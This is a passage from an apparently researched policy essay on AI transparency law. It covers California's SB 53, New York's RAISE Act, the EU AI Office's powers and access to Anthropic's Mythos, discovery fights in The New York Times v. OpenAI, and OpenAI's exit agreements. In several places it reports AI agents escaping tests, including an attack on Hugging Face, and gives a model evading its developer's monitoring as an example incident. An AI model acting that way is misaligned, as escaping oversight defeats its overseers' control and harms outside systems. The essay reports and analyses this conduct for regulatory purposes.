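SB 53's published safety frameworks look more vulnerable. Like a climate-risk report, a framework requires a company to discuss the probability and seriousness of future dangers, on which reasonable people disagree. Hattingh argues that SB 53 is legally safer than AB 2013 because it concerns large losses of life and exempts trade secrets. But his argument, written in January, addresses the taking of property, and a trade secret exemption does not answer a claim about speech. California has better arguments than in the climate case,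 since a framework describes how a company tests and controls its own product, and preventing mass deaths is among the most compelling interests a state can have. If a court blocked the frameworks, however, the public would lose most of the information SB 53 provides.

### Why confidential reports are safer, and what the public loses

SB 53's confidential reports would be much harder to challenge. A secret that only the state has read is still hidden from competitors, so it keeps most of its commercial value and the owner has lost little that a court could call property. A challenge on free speech grounds would also be much harder. According to PPC Land, Bernal distinguished a duty to report to the government from a duty to address the public directly, which generally faces strict scrutiny unless it concerns commercial speech. In Stolfi, according to the petition by PhRMA (2026), the drug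 makers' association, the Ninth Circuit applied only intermediate scrutiny to requirements to give the government information about particular products.

Companies may also be franker in a confidential report, which is the theory behind NASA's aviation reporting system. But confidentiality prevents anyone outside the government from checking what it does with the information. If the Office of Emergency Services receives a report that a model evaded its developer's monitoring, and the office does nothing, the public will not know that there was anything to act on. Researchers can't compare the report with their own findings, and customers of the same model can't look for the same problem. California's officials will usually have only the company's short description, with no equivalent of the Cruise video to check it against.

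The annual report will not fill this gap. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they may report only a few incidents a year, so details about an incident could identify the company. The Act requires the state to leave out such details, which means it must describe incidents so generally that readers learn little.

California may also find it hard to withdraw the confidentiality it has promised. Under Monsanto, a promise of confidentiality creates an expectation, and the government must compensate the company if it breaks that promise. SB 53's promise is weaker than the pesticide law's because it exempts the reports from records requests but doesn't forbid officials to share them. Still, a company that filed under these rules could argue that California had no right to publish its trade secrets later. The legislature can set different rules for future reports, as Congress did in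 1978, and this would be simplest before many reports have been filed.

A better division would separate the facts of an incident from the technical explanation. The state could publish the company's name, the date, the type of harm and whether the model was in internal use, but keep confidential how the model got out. A rival would gain almost nothing from the published facts. Companies would dislike the publicity, but by the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Monsanto footnote, a company that loses customers because they learn of a danger has not lost a trade secret.

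### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature has since amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. If a similar law had covered the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had recognised it as a reportable incident on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July. The shorter deadline makes little difference if a company decides that an incident does not qualify. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

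Illinois's SB 315, which Transformer lists with the California and New York laws, adds audits from 2028. If auditors could read the unredacted documents, someone other than the company would know what had been redacted, which would address one of SB 53's main weaknesses. The benefit will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and how much of their findings they may publish.

The federal FRONTIER Act was still a bill in December 2026, so it had not changed any company's duties. A federal law could strengthen California's system or remove it. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, even if the reports never come to California. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress passed weaker rules and barred states from adding to them, California could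 lose its confidential reports as well as its public ones.

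## The European Union's AI Office and access to Anthropic's Mythos

SB 53 gives California written reports about AI models but no right to test them. The European Union's AI Act gives officials that right, but the right took effect only on 2 August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, which the EU was anxious to examine.

Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company decided against a general release. Instead, it gave the first version, Mythos Preview, to selected partners under its Project Glasswing programme, so they could fix their systems before criminals exploited the same flaws. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reports about 40 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Google. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models,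 was also able to examine it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, was not given access to Mythos. By May it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was too early to speculate about access. OpenAI had volunteered access to its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier would not say whether the Commission had asked for Mythos. If it had not, Anthropic looks less obstructive than the comparison with OpenAI suggests.

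Anthropic's security argument is a strong reason to keep Mythos from the public and a weaker reason to keep it from a regulator, though every additional organisation with access gives hackers another target. When a journalist asked how the Commission would protect the models it received, Regnier gave no details.

StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic needed the US government's approval to give the EU access to Mythos, and that the government at first opposed sharing the model with foreign governments because it wanted to preserve the American lead in AI.

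In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides then spent months negotiating the type and scope of that access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). One open question was what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. It was sensible to settle this first, because a model that searches an agency's software for weaknesses may reveal them to the model's owner. The White House also restricted foreign access to Mythos for a time.

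On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version than the April preview. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months of negotiations, starting from that preview. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts three, starting when Mythos 5 was released to selected partners. ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, and Bloomberg's source said the British institute did not get it either. No wider access had become public by early December.

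ENISA can share its findings with the Commission, but it does not enforce the AI Act's rules on AI models. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces them. The EU therefore gained access to test Mythos by negotiating, without using the powers it had acquired in August.

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

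The Commission has four main powers over these providers:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It does not have to suspect a violation. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office can hold informal talks first. An official panel of independent scientists can also ask for information through the Commission, if at least a third of its members agree, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.
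2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** The AI Office can test a model if the information it received was insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from a majority of the panel. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can request access through an API, the connection that software developers use, or by other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.
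3. **Require changes (Article 93).** The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
4. **Impose a fine (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

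The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can fine a company for a misleading answer to the first request, or for refusing access to a model, without proving that the model is dangerous. But it must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines.

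Article 92 mentions source code but not a model's weights. "Other technical means" might include them, though Anthropic would probably contest that.

### Trade secrets in the Commission's hands

A provider can't refuse a request on the grounds that the answer contains trade secrets. Article 78 protects those secrets, expressly including source code, after the Commission receives them. Officials must keep them confidential, ask only for data that are strictly necessary, protect the data against hackers and delete them once they are no longer needed. The protection has exceptions taken from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, including for press freedom and for reporting misconduct in the public interest. The outside scientists have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission.

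These rules resemble American protections for confidential business information. However, people in the EU can request documents from its institutions, and the Commission must refuse if publication would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 of the American Freedom of Information Act has no such override. A journalist who wanted a company's incident reports could therefore argue that the public needs to see them. That argument would be hard to win, because EU courts have let the Commission presume that its competition files should stay confidential while a case is open, and it would probably claim the same for AI cases.

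### What signatories of the Code of Practice report

The Act states providers' duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes them in detail. Companies sign it voluntarily, and those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

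That chapter requires signatories to send the AI Office two main documents about models with systemic risk. The first is a framework that explains how the company assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The company must send it unredacted within five business days of confirming it. The second is a Model Report on each new model, which gives the results of its risk assessment, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, and the company may redact it only if national security law requires this. That exception could matter a great deal for an American company, given the US government's interest in who sees Mythos.

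Signatories must also report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 to 15 days for most other serious harm. If the Code applied to the attack on Hugging Face, the five days began no later than 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely source, so the report was due by 25 July. California's deadline would have been ten days later.

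The public gets much less information. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company that trains an unusually safe model might not have to publish anything.

California also lets companies redact what they publish, but there the developer may hold the only complete copy. Under the Code, the AI Office has the full text and can compare it with the public summary. If a company cut an embarrassing test result that revealed nothing useful to competitors or hackers, an official could notice and ask why.

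### Models that never reach the EU market

The Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, but some of the most worrying models never reach the market. Outsiders rarely know these internal models exist, so the AI Office may learn nothing about them without a legal right to ask.

Under the Act, a company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of business, even for free. Anthropic may have done this with Mythos Preview if it supplied the model to even one partner for use in the EU. OpenAI's research model, which was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, is a harder case because OpenAI did not sell it to anyone.

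The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying them "for own use in the Union". On the narrow reading, this phrase does not cover the research model, because it refers to systems rather than models and OpenAI's researchers mostly work in California. Under the Act's introductory notes, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, and separately exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research.

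The wider reading starts from the fact that an AI agent is a system, made by connecting a model to tools. If a company's engineers in Dublin or Paris use that system every day, the company has arguably put it into service for its own use in the Union. The introductory notes treat a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. Commission guidelines from 2025 support part of this view, since they count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights in the EU. An agent that writes much of the code for a public chatbot seems essential to such a product.

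The wider reading is convincing for an internal model that does ordinary work in European offices, but less so for one that escapes from a test in California. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

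Scannell has the stronger argument on the wording. The research exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the hacked website was a real one. But the Act defines such testing as a trial to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended to run a trial on that website.

The Commission's better argument is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Providers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, which begins, under the Commission's guidelines, at the start of its main training run. If a company later sells the model in the EU, officials can ask what went wrong in the laboratory, but this argument would not cover a model that the company never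 sells.

Four members of the European Parliament also think the Act does not apply to research and testing, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* They were campaigning for new rules on AI companies' liability, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but one of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act and knows better than most what the negotiators agreed. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, and none had ruled on it by early December.

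### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is probably too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

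The Commission sent one set of questions to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. It also asked whether they ran models in environments that the models could not break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had failed to publish the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

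Mätzler reports that the requests were headed "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, though it may be fined for a misleading answer. Only a request made by formal decision compels it to answer. Article 91 doesn't make this distinction and obliges the provider to answer, so the first letters were legally binding. But a company that ignored one would probably have received another before being fined, since Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request first.

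The Commission did not at first name the companies it had asked for information, according to *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama). *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but Euronews reported in October that the Office had found the documents insufficient.

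On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

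OpenAI and Anthropic filed reports, which suggests that they were not relying on the narrow reading to stay silent, but a company can report as a precaution and still deny that it had to. The reports are not public, though Euractiv had reported by late August that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order to change or withdraw a model, or a fine. Requesting information may be a sensible first step, but the Commission has not yet shown that it can make a reluctant company open a model to inspection.

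### Staff and secure facilities

The AI Office employs about 125 people, according to AFP. An earlier report by Pisonero Hernández, for the news service Agence Europe, counted 140 staff, including 40 working on AI safety. Those 40 have to read the frameworks and Model Reports, follow up incidents and prepare any evaluations. If they demanded all the records behind OpenAI's incident review, they would receive more than they could search, since OpenAI itself needed AI models to search them. They will have to ask for selected logs and largely trust the company's description of what else exists. Hiring outside experts would help, but the experts would have to be independent of companies that employ much of the field's talent.

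Testing a model through an API requires little special equipment, because the model stays on the company's servers, but the company can see what the officials are testing. Holding source code or weights would give the AI Office more independence, but would also make it a target for foreign intelligence agencies. In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but did not say when they would be ready. Until they are, a company could reasonably object to handing over its most sensitive files, since Article 78 requires adequate security.

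The Commission may also face opposition from the US government. Before August, Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary", but an EU official admitted to AFP that the trouble over Mythos could recur. If the US government forbids Anthropic to share its next model with foreigners, the company can't obey both the US and the EU, and the Commission would struggle to prove that Anthropic had refused access intentionally or negligently. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission could still order Anthropic to withdraw an earlier model from the EU market, but that would hurt the company's European customers and leave the AI Office without access to the new model.

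## The New York Times v. OpenAI: what a court can make a developer hand over

A private party can also force an AI developer to open its records by suing it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers later sued too, including the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and Ziff Davis. Sidney Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, now presides over 16 copyright cases against OpenAI. OpenAI says that training a model on published text is fair use, an exception in copyright law. Most of the evidence about what OpenAI copied and what ChatGPT repeats to users is on the company's own servers.

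### From request to protective order

Discovery starts with a written request. Under the federal rules, each side may ask for anything that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged, such as a client's messages to a lawyer. The Times sent its first requests on 23 February 2024, asking for documents about the use of its articles in training and a list of every item in the training data.

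The other side can object, and AI companies usually argue that the material is irrelevant, that producing it would be too much work, that it contains trade secrets or that it would expose their users' private lives. The lawyers have to try to settle the dispute themselves before asking a judge to order the material handed over. In the OpenAI cases, a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, rules first. The loser has 14 days to object to Stein, who can overturn her decision only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law.

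Trade secrecy rarely lets a company withhold evidence entirely in a civil case. The rules let a judge limit how a company reveals a secret, and judges normally do this through a protective order. A typical order sorts documents into tiers. The opponent's employees may read the lowest tier, but only its outside lawyers and approved experts may read the highest, and they may use what they learn only for the lawsuit. A newspaper's outside lawyers can therefore examine data that its reporters and executives are not allowed to see.

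### The training data and the lost search results

OpenAI agreed to let the publishers inspect its training data, but negotiating the terms took months. At a hearing on 12 September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools for searching the data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set-up in a single room in San Francisco where the publishers could run searches on OpenAI's laptops. Wang asked why it would be more efficient for the publishers to do the searching, but ordered the sandbox.

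Much of this account comes from the publishers' later motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In it, they complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running.

In November 2024 the publishers lost all their programs and search results on one of the two virtual machines OpenAI had set up for them. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, though their lawyers said at the time that they had no reason to think the loss was deliberate. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed improper handling of the sandbox. The publishers had spent more than 150 hours on the work, and they said the recovered data was too unreliable to show where OpenAI had used their articles.

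Whoever was at fault, the arrangement was obviously weak because the publishers' evidence was on a machine that their opponent controlled, and they had to search it themselves although OpenAI knew the data far better. They responded by asking OpenAI to admit or deny having used their works. OpenAI counted nearly 500 million questions in the request and called it unreasonable, which seems fair.

The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would itself search for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. Cen and colleagues point out that these searches can miss an article that another website paraphrased, or republished without the original address. But the arrangement moved much of the work to OpenAI, which had the data.

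### The 20 million conversations

In May 2024 the publishers also asked for ChatGPT conversations related to their content. OpenAI answered that it compresses old conversations for storage and can't search the text without decompressing billions of them, so the parties decided to use a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted.

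In May 2025 Wang also ordered OpenAI to preserve, as possible evidence, all the conversations it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. Stein left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users delete conversations because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

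The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI had promised to hand over the whole sample. In October 2025, OpenAI offered to search the sample for terms related to the publishers' works and produce the matches. The publishers said OpenAI was breaking its promise and asked Wang to order it to produce the whole sample.

She did so on 10 November 2025. OpenAI had to deliver the conversations by 14 November, or within seven days after it finished removing identifying details. OpenAI (2025) objected to Stein that the order would expose people who had nothing to do with the case. It argued that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money. It added that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant. In a sample of 20 million, that is 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI also noted that the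 Times had claimed reporters' privilege over its own chatbot logs.

Wang refused to reconsider. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that she found even conversations that reproduce none of the publishers' articles relevant to fair use, because one test of fair use is whether the new product harms the market for the original. If people ask ChatGPT for the news instead of reading a newspaper, that could count against OpenAI even when the answer copies nothing word for word.

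Stein upheld Wang's ruling on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought the small sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protected them enough. (National Law Review gives inconsistent figures for the sample's share of OpenAI's logs. It says the sample was 0.5%, which would mean four billion logs in total, but also says OpenAI had tens of billions.) OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped telephone calls, but Stein said ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, he also held that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

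### Did the publishers need all of them?

OpenAI's privacy objection deserved to be taken seriously. Cen and colleagues note that the company has used people's conversations to train its models. But a user who allowed that did not necessarily agree to let a newspaper's lawyers read the conversations. Removing names doesn't always hide a person's identity, because someone who describes an unusual illness, a small town and a divorce may be recognisable to anyone who knows them.

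Whether the publishers needed 20 million conversations depends on what they wanted to prove. By their estimate, relevant conversations are so rare that 100,000 random ones would probably contain between one and six. But 100,000 would be enough to measure how often people use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper. If the true share were 1%, an estimate from that sample would normally be within 0.1 percentage points of it. Wang could have ordered OpenAI to search all 20 million for the publishers' content and hand over the matches, along with 100,000 random conversations. That would have given the publishers much of what they needed, and nearly all users' conversations would have stayed with OpenAI.

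The publishers would probably answer that search terms miss paraphrases, and that they couldn't trust OpenAI to do the searching. What happened next makes that worry hard to dismiss.

### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while its objection was still pending. It had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable".

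On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, with protection for users' privacy. These date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they may contain more copying than later conversations. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reports that Wang also found OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, unprepared for his deposition (sworn questioning before trial). He had to testify again in April.

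The News Plaintiffs say this second deposition showed that OpenAI had misled the court for two years. They say OpenAI had already searched for their content in an internal project called Giraffe, while telling Wang that such searches were impractical. They also say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals despite the preservation order.

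OpenAI's spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August the company told the court it had neither violated the order nor misrepresented its ability to search. It had said earlier that the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers asked for. That may be true, since a tool that checks one set of conversations for copied passages can't necessarily search a compressed archive. But if OpenAI had already run such searches, it should have told Wang before she and the publishers spent months working around its supposed inability to run them.

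No ruling on the sanctions appears to have been reported since. In early November 2026, the parties were also waiting for Stein to rule on summary judgment, which would decide some or all of the issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Trade secrets, lawyers' messages and source code

In both disputes, OpenAI's commercial secrets affected how the other side got access more than whether it got access. The publishers' experts had to travel to San Francisco and work on OpenAI's machines, but they could search the training data.

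Attorney-client privilege is much stronger. OpenAI had deleted two collections of books it once used for training, and the authors suing it wanted its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the messages because she thought it had waived the privilege. Stein reversed her on 6 February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein reverses Magistrate Judge's ruling on OpenAI's attorney-client privilege* (2026). A protective order would not make the messages available, because privilege keeps them from the other side's lawyers too.

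Criminal defendants have had much less success against trade secrecy than the publishers. Cen and colleagues found that courts refused access in 21 of 24 proceedings where someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. In one Californian case, the court thought the published descriptions and studies were enough for the defendant. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021 and ordered access. The developer had written six of the seven studies himself, and an audit of a similar program had found a choice in its code that could exaggerate the likelihood of guilt and that nobody could have found in the published description. The auditors had that code only because a judge in an earlier case had made the program's owner hand it over.

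### What keeps plaintiffs from the evidence

A lawsuit normally has to survive the defendant's motion to dismiss before discovery can go far, so the plaintiff must first describe a plausible claim without the company's records. In December 2025 Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed two of Ziff Davis's claims against OpenAI and part of a third, and let three others that OpenAI had challenged continue. Because anyone can use ChatGPT, the Times's lawyers could attach examples of the chatbot reciting its articles. Someone harmed by a model that a company uses only internally can't test it for similar evidence.

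Cen and colleagues call the result a Catch-22, in which plaintiffs need evidence to justify their request for evidence. In one of their examples, a visa applicant in Canada wanted to know how a program called Chinook had affected an immigration officer's decision. The government said the program only displayed information. The court accepted this and refused access to the officer's working notes as irrelevant, though the notes might have shown whether the government was right. The government had already deleted the program's spreadsheets, as it did every day.

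Discovery is also expensive. The Times had spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies by July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. The dispute over OpenAI's records has involved at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences, according to the publishers' motion. Few individuals could pay for that much litigation, or for experts who know how to search a training dataset.

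The public sees little of what a plaintiff finds. In the public copy of the sanctions motion, redactions cover most of what Monaco admitted, so readers know that the publishers think he exposed a deception but not exactly what he said. Regulators usually have no better access, because a protective order stops the lawyers from sharing the records. An agency would have to ask the judge to change the order or demand the records from the company.

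A settlement can end the process at any time, as it did in the Character.AI cases. Until then, plaintiffs depend on the company's account of what it has. In Benavides v. Tesla, the plaintiffs needed a hacker to show that Tesla's account was wrong.

### A test for judges, and adverse inference

Cen and colleagues studied court cases about AI and older automated systems. They sorted the arguments companies use to resist disclosure into ten recurring types, illustrated mainly by eight cases. They also identified seven things companies usually have more of than their opponents: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Their examples are disputes over access, so they are better evidence of how companies resist disclosure than of how often companies succeed. The count of TrueAllele cases is an exception, but it covers only one product.

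They propose that judges decide such disputes in three steps:

1. Ask whether the plaintiff is unable to prove the claim with what it has, but could prove it with what the company has. If not, refuse the request.
2. Work out the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the basis of its claim. Compare the benefit of the requested access, divided by its risk to the company, with the same ratio for that minimum. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high.
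3. Let the company offer something else, such as a sandbox or a limited search, as long as it is equally useful to the plaintiff and its ratio is no lower.

Benefit means roughly what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access by itself, and risk means the company's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a publisher has found a chatbot reproducing its articles. The minimum would be permission to query all the relevant models. In invented figures, that might be worth $2 million to the publisher and carry a risk of $100,000, a ratio of 20. A search of the training data worth $10 million with a risk of $400,000 has a ratio of 25, so it passes. A full copy of the data worth $12 million with a risk of $6 million has a ratio of 2, so it fails.

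Judges will not have reliable figures like these. The company knows far more than the plaintiff about the risk it faces and has an incentive to exaggerate it, so step 2 partly recreates the problem it is supposed to solve. The test is more useful for organizing the argument. Under it, a company that cites trade secrets must say how likely a leak is and how much money it would lose, and a plaintiff must explain why a cheaper form of access would not be enough.

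In the third step, a company could also withhold the evidence and accept an adverse inference, which means that the judge or jury may assume the evidence was unfavourable to it. The company would probably lose on that issue, but it might choose this if it valued the secret more than the lawsuit.

Courts already use adverse inferences as a penalty when a party destroys evidence. For lost electronic records, the federal rules require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them, which is hard to prove. The publishers have asked Wang and Stein for something similar. They want the court to find that ChatGPT's logs show substantial and systematic copying of their work, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly, and to instruct the jury accordingly.

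An adverse inference can be fair to a plaintiff without informing anyone else. If a worker sued over a blow from a humanoid robot, the manufacturer could accept an inference that the robot's arm was dangerous, pay damages and keep its force readings secret. Future buyers would be no better informed, and a rich company might consider the secrecy worth the damages.

### Records that became public

Discovery material becomes public mainly when someone files it with the court. The public has a presumptive right to see documents that a judge relies on, and a company that wants them sealed has to give reasons.

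In the authors' suit against Anthropic, this exposed a secret book-scanning project. A 2025 ruling described how the company had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. The judge held that this was lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Planning documents unsealed in January 2026, after the settlement, showed that the project was called Panama, that it aimed to scan all the books in the world and that Anthropic wanted to keep it secret. The company may have feared that competitors would copy the idea, or that people would dislike the destruction of so many books.

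Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, made public entries from the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In 2017 he wrote about turning the non-profit into a company without Musk, and worried that it would be a lie to claim commitment to the non-profit and then convert it within months. OpenAI said Musk had quoted the journal out of context.

The publishers and authors in the copyright cases then asked for the journal too. OpenAI called the request a "severe invasion of privacy", according to Law360, but Wang ordered the company to hand over parts of it in her ruling of 9 March.

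## Employees' silence: OpenAI's exit agreements and the engineer dismissed by xAI

The New York Times has spent years and millions of dollars trying to obtain OpenAI's records. Some of the company's employees could have described those records in an afternoon. But until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI risked losing a great deal of money if they criticised it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

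OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Employees who leave a company normally keep such units once they have vested. But OpenAI's termination papers required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested units, and the release contained the promise not to criticise. The company could also exclude former employees from the occasional share sales that were their main chance to turn the units into cash, so even those who had signed risked losing that chance if they spoke out.

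Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement. He put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), a commentary in favor of stronger laws.

Sam Altman apologised the day after Vox's report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. The signature doesn't prove that Altman lied, because he may not have read the documents closely. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released them from their promise not to disparage the company, except where it had made the same promise in return.

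OpenAI may well have never taken anyone's equity, but a threat like this deters people from speaking even if it is never carried out. The secrecy clause also made the terms hard to challenge, because people who had signed could not warn those about to leave.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. They said the company had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward the government might pay them for it. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to report and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. An SEC rule forbids companies, including private ones, and individuals from impeding anyone who wants to report possible securities violations to the commission.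 In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for requiring departing employees to waive whistleblower rewards. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI, though it often closes inquiries without saying so.

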